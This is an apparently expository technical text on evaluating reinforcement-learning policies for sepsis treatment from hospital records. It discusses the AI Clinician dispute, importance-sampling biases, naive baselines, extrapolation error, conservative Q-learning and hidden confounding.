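In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 300 are mildly ill and 700 are severely ill. Doctors give the mildly ill neither drug, and 5 percent of them die. They treat all the severely ill, and 25 percent of those die. On the ±100 scale, ignoring the discount, the average return is 90 for the mildly ill and 50 for the severely ill, so the value of the doctors' policy is 62. If 60 percent of the severely ill would die without treatment, the true value of never treating anyone is 13.

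Weighted importance sampling keeps only the patients whose doctors never gave a drug. These are the 300 mildly ill patients, and the estimate is 90.

The log contains no untreated severely ill patients. If it covered everything the target policy might do, the weights would average about 1 over all 1,000 patients. They average 0.3, which is a sign of missing coverage, but dividing by the sum of the weights hides this in the final estimate. If doctors had left a few severely ill patients untreated, those patients would get very large weights and could correct the estimate. In real records, such a patient would have to go without both drugs at every step of the stay, which hardly ever happens.

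Gottesman and colleagues found this effect in hospital records in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, never treating seemed to outperform the learned policy, random doses and the doctors. The weighted doubly robust estimator didn't rank never treating clearly first, but its estimates for never treating and for random doses varied so much between splits of the data that it couldn't firmly rank either policy below the doctors.

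### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A figure in Komorowski and colleagues' 2018 paper shows the estimated values of the doctors' policy, the AI policy and two naive baselines, a zero-drug policy and a random policy, across the 500 versions of the model. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that the zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of those versions, and wrote that this "does not pass the smell test."

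They argued that the same flaw inflated the AI policy's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. But if the AI policy would have chosen differently along the way, that patient gets almost no weight in its score, so the death barely counts against it. In their words, the AI policy "does not get graded on the tough cases." They also noted that nearly two thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, which helps explain why a policy of giving no drugs matched the care of so many easy patients.

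In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, and said it therefore should not be compared with the other two. They denied that the AI policy had the same problem. They argued that a strong bias toward healthy patients would make the AI policy usually recommend no drugs, but it gives more vasopressor on average than doctors do. They added that the doctors' policy has the lowest value of the three, even though it is closer to zero-drug than the AI policy is.

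The explanation of the zero-drug score is correct, but it means that weighted importance sampling produced a badly misleading number that looked normal, because of which patients kept their weight. Average doses can't show whether the same happened to the AI policy. Suppose that, in the example above, a policy gives nothing to the mildly ill and twice the doctors' dose to the severely ill. It uses far more of both drugs than the doctors do. But no severely ill patient in the log received those doses, so the estimate again comes only from the 300 mildly ill patients and is still 90.

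The doctors' low score doesn't support the defense either. When the target policy is the doctors' own, every patient has about the same weight, so the weighting doesn't inflate their score by favoring some patients.

Jeter and colleagues also overstate their case when they suggest that the program can learn to "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in hard cases. The learning algorithm maximized value in the fitted model of patients and never used the importance sampling score. The program's developers used that score only afterwards, to pick one of the 500 versions. Picking the highest scorer does favor versions that happened to recommend different treatment from what doctors gave patients who died, so a weaker form of the criticism is plausible.

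Komorowski and colleagues have good grounds for criticizing the attempted reproduction of the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues built their own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. About 40 percent of these patients died, roughly twice the rate in the original data. In one patient, their model recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour period of low blood pressure. This is weak evidence of what the AI Clinician would have recommended. Komorowski and colleagues also object that a cohort of treated patients largely leaves out the decision of when to start a drug, which is among the hardest. Nor can the cohort reproduce the result that prompted the inquiry, because no patient in it matches a policy of never giving drugs.

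The most useful evidence would be how sick the most heavily weighted patients were and how long they stayed. Neither the critique nor the reply reports this for the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues tested a similar policy, and the 25 patients whose treatment matched it had unusually short stays, which favors the critics' suspicion.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes an even worse policy that would score well, which is to withhold treatment only from critical patients. Doctors rarely do that, so the evaluation would give almost no weight to the patients most likely to die and would leave out most of the negative rewards. The team decided not to use off-policy evaluation. They argued instead that their policy made physiological sense, and did not claim that it would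 improve outcomes.

### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

The AI Clinician's other main evidence is the low mortality among patients whose doses matched its advice. This comes from a plot of mortality against the average gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, and doesn't use importance weights. The curve is U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap is near zero.

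Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, a policy of random doses, and a policy of never treating. The three plots looked very similar, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

For the policy of never treating, the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended is the dose the patient received. Its curve therefore plots mortality against dose, and mortality rises with dose because doctors give more to sicker patients. The other policies produce similar curves because of how researchers divide the doses into levels. In the data that Luo and colleagues prepared for *Position*, the four non-zero levels of fluid have medians of 40, 94, 315 and 950 mL per four hours. The AI Clinician's plot runs from −1,200 to +1,200 mL. On that scale, recommending 40 or 94 mL is almost the same as recommending nothing, and only the top level shifts a patient far along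 the axis. If a learned policy reserves that level for the sickest states, the patients who received much less than it recommended will also die often, whatever the right dose was, and this would produce the other side of the U.

Jeter and colleagues made a similar point about confounding, noting that a patient who got 800 mL more than the program recommended may have been sicker to begin with. They also observed that the curves differ between the two databases. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled when patients got up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended, while in the larger database it hardly changed. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues attributed the difference partly to noise in the smaller sample. They also presented a new plot that adds up the absolute gaps, so that doses above and below the recommendation no longer cancel. The confounding remains, since patients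 with long stays and large doses will still tend to accumulate large gaps.

Versions of the method are still in use. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluates policies by regressing patients' outcomes on how far doctors deviated from the recommendations. It avoids the standard estimators because each of its policies learned from a different reward, so there is no common scale of value. But one of the outcomes is treatment burden, the average amount of fluid and vasopressor given per step. A policy of never treating would pass this part of the test by construction, because any deviation from its recommendations is itself the treatment given.

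A related check is whether the actions to which a model assigns high values are associated with good outcomes. The AI Clinician paper plots this relationship, and *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* reports that kidney injury after surgery was less common when the physicians' actions had higher estimated returns. A model can pass this check just by identifying who is sick. It will assign low values to everything doctors do for a dying patient, and the patient will usually die, but this doesn't show that any other action would have been better.

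### Naive baselines against trained policies

*Position*, a paper by Luo and colleagues, is the largest test of naive baselines on sepsis records. It compares 10 policies on 9 measures, across 13 patient groups, 3 rewards and 5 random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the measures estimate policy value, and the other four compare the policy's actions with the doctors'.

Five policies don't depend on the patient's condition. One gives no drugs, one gives the highest level of both drugs, one alternates at random between these extremes, one chooses uniformly at random among the 25 actions, and one draws each action as often as doctors used it overall. A sixth policy imitates the doctors, and the other four were trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms DQN, CQL, IQL and BCQ. The estimates below are for all test patients, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for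 death in hospital. The doctors' observed return was 61.54.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 84.29 | −0.95 |
| Highest doses | −89.05 | −0.38 |
| Alternating | 84.29 | −0.66 |
| Uniformly random | 86.80 | −0.58 |
| Overall frequency | 86.87 | −0.49 |
| Imitation | 86.66 | −0.54 |
| DQN | 87.62 | −0.35 |
| CQL | 89.37 | −0.51 |
| IQL | 84.29 | −0.54 |
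| BCQ | 84.29 | −0.95 |

Under weighted importance sampling, four of the five naive policies score more than 20 points higher than the doctors. Only DQN and CQL score higher than the best naive policy, and by less than 3 points. Under the other two rewards, which are based on an organ-failure score and an early-warning score, the overall-frequency policy outscores every trained policy and the doctors.

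The number 84.29 appears four times. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, the return of a patient who survived and whose record lasted the full 18 steps. Nearly all the weight must have been on one such patient, or on a few with records of the same length. This also explains why so many bad policies score higher than the doctors. Judging by the doctors' return, about six in seven patients survived. A survivor's return is at least 84.29, while the doctors' average is much lower because it includes the deaths. If nearly all the weight falls on one roughly arbitrary patient, almost any policy will seem to beat the doctors about six times in seven. Weighting that favored healthy patients would raise those odds further, but it isn't needed to produce this effect.

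The AI Clinician's 84.5 is uncomfortably close to this number. In Komorowski and colleagues' second database, 16.4 percent of patients died in hospital, so the doctors' policy would be worth 67.2 without discounting. The estimate of 56.9 implies that discounting lowered its value by about 15 percent. If discounting lowered the program's value by the same share, 84.5 corresponds to 99.8 before discounting, or practically no deaths. Reading 84.5 as 92 percent survival, which ignores the discount, therefore understates the survival rate the estimate implies. The middle half of the team's resampled estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7, which would also be expected if a few survivors had most of the weight. This may be a coincidence, and checking would require the weights.

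The doubly robust estimates fail differently. All ten are close to zero, which would mean that about half the patients die under every policy. The imitation policy tries to do what the doctors did, so it should score near 61.54, but its estimate is −0.54. Giving every patient the highest level of both drugs ranks second of the ten policies, although weighted importance sampling puts it far below all the others. Its doubly robust estimate also ranks second under the other two rewards. Testing only the zero-drug policy would have missed this, so it helps to include baselines that are bad in opposite ways.

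Luo and colleagues tried some of the usual remedies. Averaging over 100 resampled versions of the data lowered the overall-frequency policy's score from 86.87 to 54.60, from well above the doctors' score to below it, but left random doses at 84.35. When they recalibrated the model of the doctors' behavior, four naive policies still scored higher than the doctors, and the largest importance weights became even larger.

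The paper does report promising results for particular groups of patients. Among patients whose risk was falling quickly but unevenly, CQL outperformed imitation on nearly every measure under the early-warning reward. But random doses also scored higher than the doctors in this group under weighted importance sampling, which by the paper's own criterion is a reason to distrust the estimate. With the survival reward, the estimated values for the same group are 88.59 for uniformly random doses and −94.02 for doses drawn at their overall frequency. These values would mean that one policy saves nearly everyone and the other kills nearly everyone, which is hard to believe because neither uses any information about the patient.

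### What later studies compare against

Evaluations that avoid importance sampling still need naive baselines. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) cites the dispute over the AI Clinician and evaluates its policy in a simulator built from held-out patients. The policy reached a 90-day recovery rate of 88.76 percent, against 85.41 percent for the doctors' policy. When the outcome was survival at 28 days, the doctors' policy did better, with 89.57 percent against 87.08. In the simulator used for training, the learned policy cured 99.80 percent of patients, which suggests that a model fitted to records can include routes to survival that don't exist for real patients. The performance tables contain no naive policy. Without one, a lead of three points is hard to interpret, because random treatment did as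 well as the doctors in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator of the same general kind.

*Smart Imitator* compares doctors with seven learned policies for treating sepsis. The best policy has an estimated mortality of 11.87 percent, against 21.36 percent for the doctors, with an effective sample size of 860 out of 37,915. All seven policies have lower estimated mortality than the doctors, but four have a lower estimated value than the doctors under a form of weighted importance sampling. At least one of the two measures must be misleading about those four. Adding a zero-drug or random policy to the comparison would help show which.

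*EHR-MPC* (2026) compares its policy with clinicians and with other learned policies. It reports weighted importance sampling scores so that readers can compare the results with earlier sepsis work, and it acknowledges their high variance. The aim is reasonable, but a shared method makes studies comparable only if its scores track policy quality. On these records, random doses have scored about as well as trained policies.

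*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, a sedation study, relies on agreement between evaluation methods. Its policy scored 24 to 29 percent above imitation of the doctors on four estimators, and the paper treats the narrow range as a sign of stability. A fixed dosing protocol scored below imitation on the same estimators, so they don't score every policy above imitation. But an unconstrained learned policy scored 21 percent above imitation on importance sampling, even though the paper counted 8.1 percent of its actions as unsafe.

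## Actions the record does not support

A learning algorithm can go wrong during training, before anyone evaluates the policy it produces. A common failure is to recommend a treatment that doctors hardly ever tried. Learning a policy, like evaluating one, requires support, which means that doctors sometimes took the recommended action in similar states. An action can look unsupported because doctors never take it or because the log is too small to show the few times they do. More records of the same kind help only in the second case.

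### Never tried or rarely tried

Epidemiologists call this condition positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) describes a group of 15 people who all received a treatment. It may be impossible for such people to go untreated, or 1 percent of them may go untreated and the sample missed them by chance, which would happen 86 percent of the time. The data look the same either way, so telling the two apart takes outside knowledge, for instance that doctors don't give penicillin to people allergic to it.

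If the true figure is 1 percent, a sample with 10,000 such people would include about 100 who went without. If it is zero, no sample will include any. In that case, the effect of going without isn't *identifiable* for this group, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it. A statistical model can still produce an estimate from data on similar groups, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Zivich and colleagues warn that flexible machine learning doesn't remove this dependence.

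Whether doctors tried an action "in similar states" also depends on which states count as similar. Coarse groups contain more examples of each action but mix patients who need different treatments. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times, starting the sorting from a different random point each time. The new policies matched the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the figure fell to 14 percent.

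### Two untreated survivors

Suppose a log contains 402 patients in a severe state. Doctors treated 400 of them, and 45 percent of those died. They left two untreated, and both lived. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, treatment averages 10 and no treatment averages 100. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will recommend no treatment.

Two patients are very weak evidence. If 70 percent of such patients would die untreated, both would still survive 9 percent of the time. The AI Clinician has 750 states with up to 25 actions each, so a learner that takes the maximum has thousands of chances to find a small group that did well by luck. (Doctors may also have had a reason, missing from the record, to leave those two alone.)

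If doctors leave one in 200 such patients untreated, a log 100 times larger would contain about 200 untreated patients, and chance differences would mostly average out. If doctors always treat, the log contains no outcomes from which to estimate the value of no treatment. In a simple table of values, that value stays at the number the programmer entered at the start. If that number is 0 and 55 percent of treated patients die, treatment averages −10 and no treatment looks better. A neural network would instead extrapolate from other patients and actions, with no data to show whether the result is right.

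Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm, they explain, treats something rarely or never done as possibly better than treatments with known poor outcomes.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the mistaken values of unfamiliar actions *extrapolation error*. It spreads because of how the learner computes its targets. For a recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the target is

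$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a').$$

This is the formula for fitted Q-evaluation with a maximum in place of the target policy's average. If the estimated value of one action in $s'$ is much too high, the maximum will select it, and the error becomes part of the estimated value of every action that leads to $s'$.

For example, suppose doctors often give moderately ill patients either treatment A or treatment B. 10 percent of patients move to the severe state under A, and 40 percent do under B. The rest move to a state worth 80. If the severe state is worth 10, A is worth 73 and B is worth 52. But a learner that estimates the severe state's value from the two untreated survivors sets it at 100, which makes A worth 82 and B worth 88, so it recommends B. Doctors have used B thousands of times, so checking how often they took the recommended action would not reveal the error.

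Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put a bound on this process. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error after round $k$ of training and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the new error made in that round. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

The discount factor shrinks old errors only slightly. At 0.99, about 90 percent of an error can remain ten steps earlier.

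A learner that can act will eventually try an action it overrates, see a poor result and lower its estimate of that action. A learner limited to a fixed log can't make this correction. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the difference on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two learners with the same algorithm on the same records, but only one learner chose the actions that went into the records. The other did far worse in every trial. When they gave a learner a million steps of expert behavior, it soon began choosing actions the expert hadn't taken, and failed. On another simulated robot, Kumar and colleagues found that adding more expert records didn't fix the problem.

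Those robots choose from a continuous range of actions, whereas the AI Clinician chooses from only 25. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that in Atari games, which have few possible moves, existing algorithms also did worse than the policy that produced their data.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to exclude rare actions, as the AI Clinician's developers did with a cut-off of about five occurrences. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That leaves 237 states, nearly a third, in which doctors had taken it 5 percent of the time or less. A fixed cut-off excludes actions with no data, but it still allows an action taken for only six patients who happened to do well. It also excludes any better treatment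 that doctors rarely used.

*Batch-constrained* learning builds the restriction into training. In the version by Fujimoto and colleagues, one model generates actions resembling those in the log for the current state, and the learner picks the one with the highest value. They proved that the tabular form does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, from any logged state. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of patients.

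Designers must also choose how strict to make the restriction. A rule that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the doctors' forces it to choose almost at random between two treatments if the doctors did, even when it is clear from the log which is better. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed in 2019 to restrict only *which* actions the policy may use. Their error bound contains one term that grows as the permitted policies move away from the data and another that grows as the restriction rules out good policies. Loosening the restriction reduces the second term but increases the first.

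*Conservative Q-learning* permits every action but lowers the values of unusual ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual fitting error. To evaluate a policy $\pi$ against doctors' behavior $\pi_b$, the algorithm minimizes

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right],$$

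averaged over the logged states. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\right).$$

In the example with 402 patients, a policy of never treating loses $\alpha(402/2-1)=200\alpha$, and a policy of always treating loses $0.005\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the value of no treatment falls from 100 to 0 while the value of treatment stays at about 10, so the learner now recommends treatment.

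With a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, with high probability. But the penalty depends on the share of patients who got the treatment, not their number. If 2,000 of 402,000 patients had gone untreated and all had lived, the penalty would still lower the estimated value of leaving patients untreated by the same 100 points, even though 2,000 survivors are strong evidence. Researchers can use a smaller $\alpha$ when they have more data, but they must choose it without knowing the true values.

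In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), conservative Q-learning (CQL) did worse on two simulated robot tasks as the share of random behavior in the log rose. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that CQL restrains each action but not the states patients reach later, and that it tends to imitate clinicians. Methods that keep a policy near the data also showed no consistent advantage on sepsis records. In *Position*, CQL came first on the most measures under the survival reward, but DQN, which has no such constraint, came first on the most under the early-warning reward. The batch-constrained policy (BCQ) matched doctors' actions about as often as a policy of never giving drugs, with agreement scores of 0.23 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. BCQ probably almost never recommended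 drugs, so staying near the data doesn't guarantee a sensible policy.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) shows how the drawback of restricting rarely recorded choices depends on the cut-off for counting a choice as rare. The study used records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The policy can raise, lower or leave unchanged each setting of the ECMO machine or ventilator. If clinicians made a choice less often than the cut-off in similar states, the policy gives it the same probability they did. All the remaining probability goes to whichever of the other choices is estimated to be best.

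| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| Choice needs 5 examples | −3.04 | 20% |
| Choice needs 10 examples | −3.56 | 11% |
| Choice needs 15 examples | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

Even the loosest constraint is estimated to give up more than two thirds of the improvement over imitation. Some of that lost improvement may never have existed, because the estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, which has to extrapolate when a policy chooses actions the data don't cover, as the unconstrained policy probably does often. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues caution that neither their estimates nor agreement with clinicians shows that the treatment is beneficial or safe.

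### Checking recommendations against patients' notes

In trajectory inspection, a clinician compares a model's predictions for a patient with the medical notes. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a version of the AI Clinician rebuilt from its public code. The study selected cases where the model recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good outcomes, then simulated five possible courses for each patient under the learned policy.

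One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped fluids and vasopressors and were using drugs to remove excess fluid. The model recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours plus a vasopressor, which would probably have raised the risk of fluid in her lungs. Her state occurred 632 times in the training data. In those cases, doctors most often gave about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, which they did 161 times. They took the recommended action 6 times.

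All six patients who got the recommended treatment survived, as did 148 of the 161 who got the common one. This is almost no evidence that the recommended treatment was better. If both treatments had a survival rate of 92 percent, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time.

Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states where doctors had taken the recommended action least often. On average, doctors had chosen it 1.5 percent of the time, or 6.4 times per state, against 35.7 percent for their most common action. In 99 of these states the most common action included no vasopressor, but the model recommended one in 87, and in 49 of those it recommended a large dose. The 100 states made up 26.2 percent of the training data, so the problem wasn't limited to a few unusual patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that too little treatment was recommended for the sickest patients,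 while this model recommended too much for patients whom doctors would mostly have treated without vasopressors. Small samples can produce either error, depending on which rare action happened to have good results.

The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died, but survived in all five simulations. Simulated patients also left intensive care implausibly early. The developers had cut off records after 20 steps and attached the final outcome there, as if the patient had then been discharged. The model therefore learned that even patients on intensive treatment may leave at any moment. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 percent ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9 percent of real ones. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues had reported that the model reproduced the average length of stay almost exactly (14.51 steps against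 14.42), but a matching average does not show that the individual stays are realistic.

### The AI Clinician safety study

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later tested how often it made decisions that experts consider hazardous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four such decisions:

- giving little or no fluid and no vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure
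- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who has normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2 percent. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician had made such a decision, and retrained the model. The retrained model would have made 18,929 of these decisions, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians.

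This is decent evidence that the model doesn't make these four mistakes more often than doctors do, but the list leaves out a lot. The bypass patient's 848 mL over four hours is 212 mL per hour, below the study's threshold of 240 for hazardous fluid, and her vasopressor dose was a fifth of the threshold for that drug class. The recommendation would therefore have passed on all four points. The retraining also penalizes only hazardous decisions that clinicians actually made, so the log contains no penalized example of a dangerous decision in states where no clinician made it. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may also have been deliberate, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge.

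They also concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, based on estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates are hard to believe. If survival and death still counted as +100 and −100, a value of 0 means that about half of the clinicians' patients died, but only about 22 percent died in the data behind the original model. A value of 99.5 means that almost no patients would die.

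### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimism about untried actions can produce a good policy even when the reward is wrong. In the example with 402 patients, with $\alpha=0.5$ and the true reward, treatment has a value of 10 and no treatment has a value of 0. If the reward is zero for everyone, the values are about 0 for treatment and −100 for no treatment. If the reward is reversed, so that deaths count as +100, they are −10 and −200. The learner recommends treatment in all three cases because doctors nearly always treated.

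In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues found the same effect on a large scale. They trained about 16,000 policies, mostly on simulated robots, each with either the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards did better than both the behavior in the log and a program that imitated it. A few also did better than policies trained on the true reward.

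Imitation alone can't explain a policy that does better than the behavior it learned from. The explanation of Li and colleagues has two parts. First, a pessimistic learner avoids actions that could lead, even much later, to situations outside the log. They call this the *survival instinct*. In effect, the learner maximizes whatever reward it has, subject to the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\text{ is outside the log's support}\}\right]\le 0.$$

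Second, the log must have a *positive bias*, meaning that policies that satisfy this condition and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. For example, recordings of a simulated robot often stop when it falls over, so long records show mostly good walking. A learner that tries to stay where the data continue will learn not to fall. An imitator doesn't look ahead, so it may copy a common action that leads to a fall a few steps later.

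The result also holds only if the log covers what the best policy would do and the learner is pessimistic enough. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on one robot's datasets. For a running robot whose records all had the same length, learners trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the logged behavior. They also did worse than learners trained on the true reward when the data came from a mixture of policies, which offers many ways to stay within the log, some of them bad. More varied data can therefore make a wrong reward more harmful.

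Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where positive bias is likely, because qualified people make the decisions and prevent the worst mistakes. That seems right for plainly dangerous treatments. But the link between long records and good behavior may not carry over to intensive care, where many patients with short stays were less ill. If the bias is negative, pessimistic learning can fail even with the right reward.

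Good behavior from a pessimistic policy is weak evidence that its reward was right. In the extreme case, where the log comes from an optimal policy, following that policy is the only way to stay within the data, so very different rewards lead to the same behavior. The rewards might recommend different actions in situations outside the log, but that difference wouldn't show in the policy's behavior within it. Changing the reward may also fail to correct a bad habit in the data, such as treating one group of people worse than another.

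Li and colleagues recommend training the same algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards as a comparison. For sepsis, researchers could replace the survival reward with random numbers and retrain. If the new policy recommended nearly the same doses, the survival reward would have had little effect, and any sensible recommendations would come mostly from the doctors' decisions in the log.

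## Decisions whose reasons are missing or misdated in the record

A log can contain thousands of examples of every treatment and still lead to the wrong conclusion about which one works. This happens when a factor missing from the log influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. Such a factor is called a *hidden confounder*. A larger log doesn't solve the problem, and the usual warning signs, such as a low effective sample size, don't reveal it.

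### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients who look identical in its records, but 100 are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill. The doctors can see the difference at the bedside, so they treat 80 of the severely ill and only 20 of the mildly ill.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
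| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate among both severely and mildly ill patients. But treated patients die about twice as often as untreated patients overall, because most of them were severely ill. A learner without data on severity will recommend treating nobody and predict that 20 percent will die. Under that policy, 60 severely ill and 10 mildly ill patients will die, or 35 percent of all patients. Under the doctors, 30.5 percent died, and treating everyone would have lowered that to 27.5 percent. On the ±100 scale, the evaluation predicts a gain of 21 points over the doctors, but the actual result is a loss of 9 points.

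None of the checks from the earlier sections would catch this. Doctors left half of these patients untreated, so the log supports the recommended action well. Every untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the effective sample size is 100. The model of the doctors' behavior is also as good as the records allow, because doctors treated half of the patients with records like these. With 200 million patients instead of 200, the estimate would still be 20 percent, with a much narrower confidence interval.

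If the hospital had recorded severity, importance sampling would give the right answer. Untreated patients who were severely ill would get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and those who were mildly ill a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 12 deaths in the first group would then count as 60 and the 8 in the second as 10, for a total of 70, or 35 percent of 200.

Hidden confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes how undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and with it the antibiotics. If these patients also die more often because of their heart failure, early antibiotics will look more effective than they are.

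Researchers can hide a confounder themselves. Anything that varied within one of the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups and influenced the doctors is hidden from the learner, even if the hospital measured it. (Severity can also distort the reward itself, as Rhee found in the stroke records.)

### What has to hold at every step

The assumption that rules out hidden confounding is called *sequential ignorability*. Let $H_t$ be everything in the record up to decision $t$, including earlier treatments. Let $Y(a)$ be the return that a patient would have under a sequence of treatments $a$. Each patient has one such *potential outcome* for every possible sequence, but the log contains at most one of them. If $A_t$ is the treatment that the doctor chose at step $t$, the assumption requires that

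$$A_t \perp Y(a) \mid H_t \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every sequence } a,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". (The full version also covers each later state and reward.) Take all the patients with the same recorded history, some of whom got a high dose and some a low one. The assumption implies that the high-dose patients would have done as well on the low dose, on average, as the patients who actually got it.

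This assumption allows doctors to use anything in the record and to vary their choices for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as habit. But it fails if even one doctor, at one step, notices that a patient looks worse than the numbers suggest and acts on it. Namkoong and colleagues think the assumption is almost always false when nobody knows the rule that produced the decisions. Clinicians rely on what they see and on what patients tell them, and hospitals don't usually code either as data. The AI Clinician needs an even stronger version of the assumption, because it uses only the patient's current group and ignores the rest of the history.

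### How wrong an estimate could be

If the hidden factor can influence doctors without limit, we can learn very little from the log. In the example, the 100 treated patients might all have lived without treatment, or might all have died, so mortality if nobody were treated could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. The range if everyone were treated is 20.5 to 70.5 percent. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the log which policy is better.

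A *sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on the hidden factor's influence and calculates how wrong the estimate could be within that limit. Namkoong and colleagues extend a standard limit for single decisions, due to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. For two patients with the same recorded history $h$ but different hidden factors $u$ and $u'$, and for any two treatments $a$ and $a'$, they require that

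$$\frac{\pi_b(a|h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'|h,u)}{\pi_b(a|h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'|h,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

The hidden factor can multiply the odds of one treatment over another by at most $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden factor has no influence on which treatment is chosen. In the example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for the severely ill and 1 to 4 for the mildly ill, so the true $\Gamma$ is 16.

With a single decision and only two outcomes, the limit means that the odds of dying without treatment can differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between the patients whom doctors treated and those whom they didn't. The untreated patients' odds of dying were 20 to 80, or 0.25. If $\Gamma = 2$, the treated patients' odds without treatment would have been at most 0.5, so at most a third of them would have died. Treating nobody would then lead to at most 27 percent mortality. The same reasoning gives at least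 33 percent for treating everyone, so treating nobody still looks better.

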